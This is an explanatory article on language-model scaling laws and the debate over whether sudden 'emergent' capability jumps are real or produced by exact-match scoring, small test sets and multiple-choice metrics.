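# Sudden capability jumps and fragile training runs in large language models

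## How language models are trained and why their loss falls smoothly

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, take in text and assign a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers have built them at steadily larger scale since about 2020. Their average error in predicting text, one measure of their quality, has fallen so regularly that small experiments can forecast it. But scores on particular tasks have at times stayed near zero across a range of model sizes and then risen sharply. During large training runs, the error sometimes spikes or the run breaks down partway through.

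### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation. Developers fix the list of possible tokens in advance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. No human has to label anything, because the text itself contains the token that came next.

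The penalty for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.001 gives 6.91. The pre-training loss is the average penalty over many tokens, and lower is better.

Training lowers this average through many small corrections. In each training step, the program computes the model's average loss on a batch of text passages. It then works backward through the network to find the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss would rise or fall with a slight change to any one of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). An optimizer shifts every parameter a little in the direction that should reduce the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. A setting called the learning rate scales these shifts.

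The standard optimizer is Adam, which sets each parameter's step using running averages of that parameter's past gradients and of their squares. A parameter with small but consistent gradients can therefore move about as far as one with large gradients.

Kaplan's team usually trained on batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each, about half a million tokens per batch, for 250,000 steps. The learning rate rose over the first 3,000 steps (the "warmup") and then declined to zero. A run processed 131 billion tokens from a corpus of 23 billion, so it used each passage nearly six times. With larger corpora, training often uses each text only once or a few times. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the model's loss on unseen text is then almost equal to its loss on the training text.

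A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through a run, which engineers can test or use to resume training. A random seed is a number that determines the run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, so otherwise identical runs with different seeds produce different models.

### The scaling law

The cost of training has a simple approximation. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter going forward through the network and about four going backward, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs roughly 6ND operations. Given a budget of that kind, how low will the loss go? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, answered with a formula:

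$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

L is the final pre-training loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because human text is not fully predictable. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers fit the constants A, B, a and b to the results of many smaller runs. The exponents a and b set how quickly each term shrinks.

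Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Putting these constants into the formula, and letting parameters and tokens each grow tenfold at a time, gives:

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
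|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

The first tenfold increase in both model size and training data takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.40. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from 8.0% to 11.9%. The next hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by another 0.18. Every tenfold increase in both divides the size term by 2.2 and the data term by 2.3, regardless of the starting point, and this constant ratio makes each term a power law. The formula treats no particular size differently from the others, so the curve it describes has no steps.

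Increasing only the model's size or only the amount of training data soon reduces the loss little further. With only 20 billion tokens of training data, even an infinitely large model would have a predicted loss of 2.17, which is higher than that of the 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens.

### Compute-optimal training

Compute-optimal training means choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. Since compute is about 6ND, a model with twice the parameters can be trained on only half as many tokens. The best split is where a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss as much as a 1% increase in tokens. With the refitted constants, this happens at around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the table.

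In earlier work, Kaplan's team trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a smooth power law in model size, data and compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When only model size limited performance, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The team concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into larger models, with the best parameter count growing as compute to the power of 0.73. The largest models of the next two years followed that pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

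Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. All three methods found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. The group then tested this directly by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. The formula with the refitted constants shows why, since Gopher's data term is about 0.13 and its size term only 0.05, while Chinchilla's two terms are both near 0.08.

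Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap between the two studies to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the network's internal numbers, and many of their models were small enough for the omission to matter. According to the parameter counts in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's method misses 93.5% of the parameters of a 5-million-parameter model but only 8.4% of those of a 900-million-parameter one. When Pearce and Song applied the older study's counting method and model sizes to the Chinchilla formula, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. This is convincing evidence because they reproduced Kaplan's error using the formula that contradicts his result.

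The Chinchilla paper's own fit needed a correction too. Its optimizer had stopped too early, so the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, and the 2024 refit brought the formula back to the 20 that the paper's other two methods supported. What strikes me​

asured losses only faintly can still change the advice a great deal: for a 1-billion-parameter model with 20 billion tokens, the old constants (unrounded) and the new ones both predict a loss of 2.53.

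Training on 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but this doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### Limits of the formula

The constants depend on the kind of text and how the model is trained. For computer code, which is far more predictable than prose, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted 117 training runs and estimated the irreducible loss, E, at 0.2193. Another formula fitted the same runs slightly better and put E at zero. E is an extrapolation to infinite model size and data, so formulas fitted to the same runs can give different values for it.

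The formula also simplifies by adding the size term to the data term as though they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that scaling both together lowers the loss by more than such a sum allows, and that the formula's errors grow when a model has very little or very much data for its size. They corrected for this by raising the sum of the two terms to an extra power. On their own grid of runs, this cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.17% to 0.70%, but on another team's grid it cut the error only from 2.46% to 2.31%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that generic curve-fitting methods fitted the Chinchilla data better than the formula did, but led to much the same split of a budget between model size and data.

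Long extrapolations are riskier. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, but on synthetic data two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

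Such factors matter less for forecasting the loss itself, because the curve is so flat at large scale. On the constants in the table, ten times more compute for the 100-billion-parameter model would lower its loss by only about 0.05, or 2.4%. A small error in predicted loss therefore means a large error in predicted compute. Forecasts of the loss can be very accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from a project that trains language models in the open, describes a forecast registered in advance that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute.

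### Three stages of training

The formula covers pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model predicts tokens across a broad range of web pages, code and other text. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on more carefully selected data, often with longer texts. The loss is still an average penalty per token, but the new data and learning rate change the loss curve. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, for example, fits curves for this stage using the data mix, learning rate and compute as inputs.

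In reinforcement learning, the model has no fixed text to match. It writes whole answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model produces its own training material, a bad update can worsen the answers used for the next one. Developers commonly train the model on example conversations before this stage. Jumps and breakdowns occur in pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning, but L(N, D) describes only pre-training.

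### What a smooth average leaves open

Researchers still disagree about why the loss follows a power law. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue that more data lets a model use words further back in the text. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and a model can exploit a weak link only once it has enough data to distinguish it from noise. If the link weakens as distance to the power −β, and the remaining uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the length of usable context to the power −γ, the loss above its floor should fall as the amount of data to the power −γ/(2β). Both β and γ can be obtained from language statistics, without fitting to the scaling curve. The prediction matched experiments on short children's-style stories and on Wikipedia articles, though these datasets are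 small compared with those of commercial models.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the smooth fall in loss in terms of discrete skills. It assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that models learn the most frequently needed skills first, and that the frequency with which skills are needed falls as a power law down the list. Each new skill then reduces the loss by less than the one before, and the total loss declines as a power law even though each skill is learned all at once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Loss on individual subtasks dropped abruptly at different scales, while the average over all 500 fell smoothly.

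The pattern is less clear in real language. In Pythia, a family of openly released models, Michaud's group found some tokens whose loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. That fits their hypothesis if most predictions draw on many skills, but it would also fit if many skills develop gradually. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, studied single training runs and split the loss by example and by direction of movement in the parameters. In a small model learning three-digit addition, this isolated the skill of carrying a digit, which the examples' ordinary loss curves had not revealed.

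Because the overall loss is an average over all tokens, a large improvement on a few of them barely changes it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5. The overall loss falls by 0.00045, about a thousandth of the drop between the first two rows of the table. The loss curve would look just as smooth if the skill had developed slowly, so nobody can tell from the curve whether the model learned it suddenly or gradually.

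## The sudden improvements that were reported

To find out when models acquire a skill, researchers have to test it separately, usually on models of several sizes from one family. Between 2020 and 2022, several teams did this and found tasks on which every small model failed and the largest did well.

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The best-known early case comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3. OpenAI trained eight versions of the model, each on 300 billion tokens, and tested each version on 2,000 random problems per arithmetic task. Each prompt contained 50 solved problems followed by a new one. In this method, called few-shot prompting, the prompt includes solved examples but the model gets no further training. An answer counted as correct only if the entire number was right.

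| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

Accuracy on three-digit addition rose by less than one percentage point as models grew from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase. It rose by 7.5 points when the parameter count next doubled, to about 13 billion, and by another 72 points at 175 billion. Accuracy on two-digit addition began to rise sharply one model size earlier.

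Memorised answers can't explain much of this. OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems in its test and found only 17 of the 2,000. Many of the model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which is the kind of mistake a calculation produces. But the score depended on the prompt. The largest model got 34.2% of three-digit additions right with no solved examples in the prompt and 65.5% with one.

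*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports this result alongside two others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% as size grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size. The programming case is the weakest of the three, since the larger model still failed on 87% of its attempts. The paper compares such jumps to daily weather, and the smooth overall loss to seasonal averages, which vary far less.

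### Word problems and chain-of-thought prompting

Some jumps appeared only when researchers changed the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested models on maths word problems with two kinds of prompt. The solved examples in the standard prompt gave only the final answers. Those in the chain-of-thought prompt also included the intermediate steps, and the model then tended to write out its own steps before answering. The results below are for two Google model families on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MultiArith, an easier set whose problems also take several steps.

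| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, chain of thought | MultiArith, answer only | MultiArith, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 420M | 2.6% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| LaMDA 2B | 3.6% | 1.9% | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | 7.3% | 73.7% |
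| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | 42.2% | 94.7% |

Prompting the three smallest LaMDA models to write out the steps lowered their scores on both tests. These models produced fluent reasoning that made no sense. At 68 billion parameters, the same prompt nearly quadrupled the MultiArith score. With the standard answer-only prompt, LaMDA's MultiArith score barely changed across a 300-fold range of sizes, so a researcher who had tried only that prompt would have concluded that scale did not improve this skill.

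Wei and colleagues reported that chain of thought starts to help at about 100 billion parameters, but their own results suggest a less exact threshold. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model tripled its GSM8K score with chain of thought, and even the 8-billion-parameter model improved on MultiArith.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested which part of the prompt made the difference, using LaMDA 137B on GSM8K. When the examples replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, the model scored 6.4%, about the same as with no reasoning. Placing the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, and writing only an equation gave 5.4%. The extra tokens alone therefore did not help, and the model seems to have needed the steps in words before it gave an answer.

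To understand why larger models benefited more, the team read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong solutions and classed 20 as misunderstandings of the question, 18 as missing one step and 7 as other errors. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of each group. The sample is small and was sorted by hand, but the result is consistent with the idea that several skills improved together and the final answer was right only once all of them were good enough.

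### BIG-bench and its breakthrough tasks

Most of the reported jumps come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers from many institutions contributed. In the paper that introduced it, *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), Srivastava and colleagues gave each task two scores for the shape of its curve. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the task scores of a model family, ordered from the smallest model to the largest. The first score, "breakthroughness", is

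$$B = \pm\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst score does. The top of the fraction is the total change, and the bottom is the typical step from one model size to the next. "Linearity" uses the mean of the squared steps in place of the median. One huge step hardly affects a median but greatly increases a mean, so a task that improves all at once gets high breakthroughness and low linearity.

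GPT-3's three-digit addition is an example. If its scores had risen steadily over the eight model sizes, the ratio would be 7 with either the median or the mean. The actual scores give 321 with the median and 2.9 with the mean, which is a very clear breakthrough. But the median step is only 0.25 percentage points, or five problems out of 2,000, so a few lucky answers from the small models could change the 321 a great deal. Scores on two-digit addition also rose steeply, but their ratio with the median is only 33. Breakthroughness is therefore useful for sorting tasks roughly, but its exact value means little when the small models score near zero.

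Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the tasks by eye instead. Two of them labelled all 210 BIG-bench tasks, and their lists add up as follows:

| Pattern as models grow | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 |
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Other (unrelated to size, too noisy, worse with size) | 40 |

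Jumps were common, appearing in a third of the tasks. Of the 67 tasks with jumps, 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with the later PaLM. No type of task was especially likely to jump, including those that their contributors had tagged as logical reasoning. Several simple arithmetic tasks improved smoothly, a modified arithmetic task jumped, and multi-step arithmetic stayed at chance in every model.

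The catalogue also covers results from outside BIG-bench, including the arithmetic, MMLU and chain-of-thought results above, and a later survey lists 137 abilities. Some entries are techniques, such as fine-tuning models to follow written instructions. This made LaMDA models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and improved only the much larger ones.

### Two claims in one definition

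Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This definition combines a claim about how scores change with model size (they stay near chance and then rise sharply) with a claim about forecasting.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Scores that stay near zero can't be extrapolated to a jump, but another measurement of the same models might show that one is coming. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported that the loss on the correct answers to arithmetic problems fell smoothly as GPT-3-style models grew. Wei and colleagues also found that, on six of their emergent BIG-bench tasks, larger models assigned more probability to the correct answers even while accuracy was still near chance.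 They could not tell from this at what scale accuracy would rise sharply, so they still called the abilities emergent. The main dispute about these results became whether the scoring rule itself creates the jumps.

Forecasting from a flat curve went wrong in at least one case. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

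The word "emergence" also has an older meaning in physics and biology, where it usually refers to a property that a whole has and its parts lack. For example, a glass of water is either liquid or solid, but a single water molecule is neither. The definition above instead compares a large model with a smaller one. In the older sense, almost everything a language model does is emergent, including tasks on which it improves smoothly, because no single parameter can add numbers or translate a sentence. Both meanings trace back to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson that Wei and colleagues give as the source of their definition.

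### How much the curves can show

These curves have few points, and the gaps between them are widest where the jumps occur. Gopher had no version between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. Its MMLU score rose from near chance to 60% between those sizes, but a steady gain of about six points with every doubling of size would produce the same two scores. PaLM had only three sizes, each roughly eight times the one before.

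GPT-3's three-digit addition is a stronger example of a sudden improvement. Accuracy rose by less than one point in total over more than five doublings in model size, up to 13 billion parameters. The gap from 13 to 175 billion is just under four doublings, so a steady rise across it would still mean 19 points per doubling. The curve therefore bends sharply upwards on this test, wherever in the gap the rise took place.

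Each point also comes from a single training run, so nobody could say how much a second run at the same model size would have differed by chance. The chain-of-thought paper averaged its LaMDA results over five random seeds, but those seeds only shuffled the order of the examples in the prompt.

Size was seldom the only thing that changed. LaMDA's largest model had 16 times as many parameters as its 8.6-billion-parameter one and trained on five times as many tokens. Other differences also matter between model families. PaLM 62B had fewer parameters and used less training compute than GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B, but it scored above chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which they stayed near chance. Wei and colleagues gave two possible reasons: its training data had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and details of its design were different.

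### The same tests on current small models

All of these results date from 2020 to 2022, and small models now pass many of the same tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 3.7-billion-parameter model that scored 92.3% on GSM8K after mid-training, with no solved examples in the prompt. PaLM, with almost 150 times the parameters, had scored 56.9% with eight examples. The K2-Horizon model also scored 80.7% on MMLU and 84.4% on BBH, a selection of hard BIG-bench tasks.

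It has few parameters, but it trained on about 22 trillion tokens before mid-training. By the 6ND rule, that comes to about 5 × 10²³ operations, more than the 3.1 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. Extra compute can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smallest model in *K2-Horizon*, with 0.9 billion parameters, scored 53.1% on GSM8K, close to PaLM's result, with roughly 1% of PaLM's training compute. The data probably account for much of the difference, since the K2 Team's pre-training material included step-by-step solutions to about 250 million maths problems.

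## How scoring rules and averages can produce a jump

Each time developers enlarge a model, it may get slightly better at every token of an answer. On a test that gives credit only for completely right answers, its score can still stay near zero for several sizes and then climb. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that reported jumps arose in this way, with scoring rules hiding the early part of a steady improvement.

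Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make many small improvements look like one sudden jump. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the whole answer is a single choice.

### Why exact match stays near zero

Exact match gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then an answer of L tokens is right with probability p^L. For a 20-token answer, p = 0.5 gives a score of about 0.000001, p = 0.9 gives 0.12 and p = 0.99 gives 0.82. Going from 50% to 90% of tokens right removes four-fifths of a model's token errors, but the model still gets about seven in eight answers wrong.

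To connect this with model size, Schaeffer's team assumed that the loss per token on the task falls as a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The probability of a right token is e raised to minus the loss, so

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L} = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

The power law is an illustration, and the argument requires only that the loss fall smoothly. The table below shows a case where the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in parameters.

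| Relative model size | Loss per token | p | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.449 | 1.8% | 0.00001% | 11.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.670 | 13.5% | 0.03% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.819 | 36.8% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 60.7% | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.951 | 77.9% | 36.8% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 88.2% | 60.7% | 0.5 |

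The number of wrong tokens falls from the first row onwards, but exact match on 20 tokens stays near zero until the third or fourth row. Someone who tested only the three smallest models by exact match would probably conclude that scale does little for this task.

The two exact-match columns contain the same numbers, but each number appears two rows later in the 20-token column. An answer four times as long needs a quarter of the loss per token to reach the same score, which here requires a hundredfold increase in size. A longer answer therefore delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper. The steepness depends on how fast the loss per token falls. If that loss halves with every tenfold increase in size, exact match can gain at most 25 percentage points per tenfold increase, whatever the length of the answer. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose by 72 points when its size grew 13-fold.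 So the formula can explain a long flat stretch, but it produces a climb that steep only if the loss per token on the task falls much faster than it does in the table.

### Successes too rare to register

A small test can also produce a flat stretch. The second model in the table answers 0.03% of questions correctly, so it would get every question wrong on a 200-question test about 94% of the time, and on a 2,000-question test about half the time. Its plotted score would then be zero, and so would the score of a model a thousand times worse. This problem is much smaller with partial credit, because 200 answers of 20 tokens each give 4,000 tokens to judge. Schaeffer's team also named the shortage of very large models to test as a cause.

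Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the strict scoring rule and increased the number of attempts. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer a question repeatedly until one or two answers pass, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. They trained models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that success rates were around 1 in 100,000 in small models and rose steadily with size. Their tasks included Emoji Movie, from BIG-bench, which researchers often cite as an example of emergence.

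This is stronger evidence than a change of scoring rule because it keeps the same definition of success. It doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time and hides rare successes of this kind.

### Rescoring GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument in three settings. They first tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered through its public interface, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped. The team then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. On that measure, the models improved gradually.

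They also generated more test problems, and on this larger set every model scored above chance, even under exact match. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as p^L implies.

Because the outputs were identical, only the scoring rule can explain the difference between the two curves. Four models are too few to establish how smooth the second curve is. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, and a bend inside that gap would not have shown up.

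The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. The team applied the "breakthroughness" score to every combination of task, scoring rule and model family, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules. Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent tasks also showed jumps under only a few rules. There were four, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

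That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most BIG-bench tasks use those two rules, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer's team partly answered this objection by pointing out that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other scores did not jump. They also took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right option. The jumps disappeared. They could check only LaMDA this way, because BIG-bench did not hold the other model families' outputs.

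The paper also says some jumps may be flukes, because there are so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family to search. It counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, and puts the total at around a million combinations. Those numbers multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for a few odd curves to appear by chance.

For the third test, the team tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose sharply for some cutoffs. They also trained transformers to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy on single characters rose gradually. When the team gave credit only for getting every character in a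 group right, the same models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. A third type of network gave the same result on handwritten digits.

The vision experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump while the underlying error falls smoothly, but they don't show whether a scoring rule produced any particular jump in a language model. The May 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The published version calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", which is the claim the evidence supports.

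### Multiple choice and the wrong options

The p^L formula doesn't apply to multiple choice, because there is no long answer in which errors can build up. The score on a single question switches from 0 to 1 when the model assigns the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. A benchmark averages hundreds or thousands of these scores, so it rises gradually if different questions switch at different model sizes. It jumps only if many questions switch at about the same size, and the abrupt scoring rule does not by itself explain why they would.

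A year later, some of the same researchers returned to multiple choice in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The paper traces how a model's predictions are turned into an accuracy. The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could have written. Exponentiating this gives a probability, which the testing program divides by the total probability of all the listed options to get the right option's share. The model scores a point if that share is the largest.

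On a question with four options, a small model might give the right option a probability of 0.04 and each of the others 0.02. The right option has 0.4 of the total, the largest share of the four, so the model scores a point. A larger model might give the right option 0.08, one wrong option 0.10 and the other two 0.01 each. The right option's probability has doubled and its share is still 0.4, but the model gets the question wrong because one wrong option now has a larger share.

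The team tested this on twelve benchmarks with five families of openly released models, none larger than 13 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute across a family's models and checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. That fell to about 40% of the questions when the team scored the right option's share of the probability among the available options, and it fell further when they scored accuracy. The measures ranked in the same order of predictability in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic that the team checked.

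These fluctuations may not cancel out over a large benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only when one of those two is close to beating the right option. The average probability on wrong options isn't enough to work out how often that happens. The team found that probability on the right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, so it may be possible to fit a separate trend to each option. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

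These results also weaken the earlier paper's recommendation of continuous scores such as the Brier score for forecasting, because a score can change gradually and still be hard to predict. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score follows compute no better than the right option's share does, and sometimes slightly worse, because the wrong options have already entered the calculation before the Brier score is computed.

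### Opposite trends that cancel

Some benchmark averages stay flat across a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggest that the flat part contains two opposite trends. If accuracy rises with model size from 30% to 40% on the easy half of a test and falls from 20% to 10% on the hard half, the average stays at 25%. Unpredictable wrong options make a benchmark noisy, but they don't explain why its average would stay flat and then rise.

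One study tested 56 openly released models on six multiple-choice tasks that other researchers had described as emergent. It scored each answer as −(p − 1)², where p is the share of probability the model gave the right option. Higher scores are better, and a perfect answer scores zero. The study then sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them, dividing MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups.

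On the easiest questions, scores first rose with training compute, then fell, then rose again and kept rising. On the hardest questions, scores fell and then rose. The two trends roughly offset each other until scores on the easiest questions began to rise again, at about the same compute as the jump in the overall score. For MMLU, the jump began at around 3 × 10²² operations.

Wu and Lo attribute the pattern on hard questions to mid-sized models choosing a plausible wrong answer. One MMLU question asks, in effect, which way heat does *not* flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the jump gave the right answer, from cold to hot without external energy, an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", the answer a reader would pick after missing the "not". On this view, a model must be capable enough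 to recognise the topic before it can make this mistake, and more capable still to avoid it.

The dip on easy questions is harder to explain. When asked which of four foods comes from cacao seeds, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model gave chocolate a probability of 0.37, the 160-million-parameter model gave it 0.71, and the 1-billion-parameter model gave it 0.32. Wu and Lo compare this to "double descent", a pattern in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows, but they don't test whether the same mechanism causes the dip.

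The way the questions were sorted may produce part of the pattern. If small models are mostly guessing, some questions will look easy only because the models' guessing habits happen to favour the right option, and others will look hard because those habits favour a wrong one. When the habits fade in larger models, accuracy on both groups moves back towards chance. And while the overall score is flat, a gain in one group has to come with a loss in another, so the cancellation alone is not surprising. It does support the paper that the same sorting produced no such pattern on ARC, HellaSwag or a BIG-bench task about stories, where scores improve steadily with scale. But small models already do better than guessing on tasks like these, so the sorting would cause less distortion there.

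In another check, they scored the right option by its plain probability instead of its share, and the decline disappeared on two tasks, BIG-bench arithmetic and questions in Persian. On these tasks, the share had fallen because the wrong options gained probability faster as the models grew, not because the right option lost any.

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It uses only models below the jump and works as follows:

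1. Sort the questions into three groups by difficulty.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial in log compute to the scores of the easy group and a second-degree polynomial to those of the hard group.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them, on the reasoning that the overall score lies in between.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using the relationship between the two scores in the small models.

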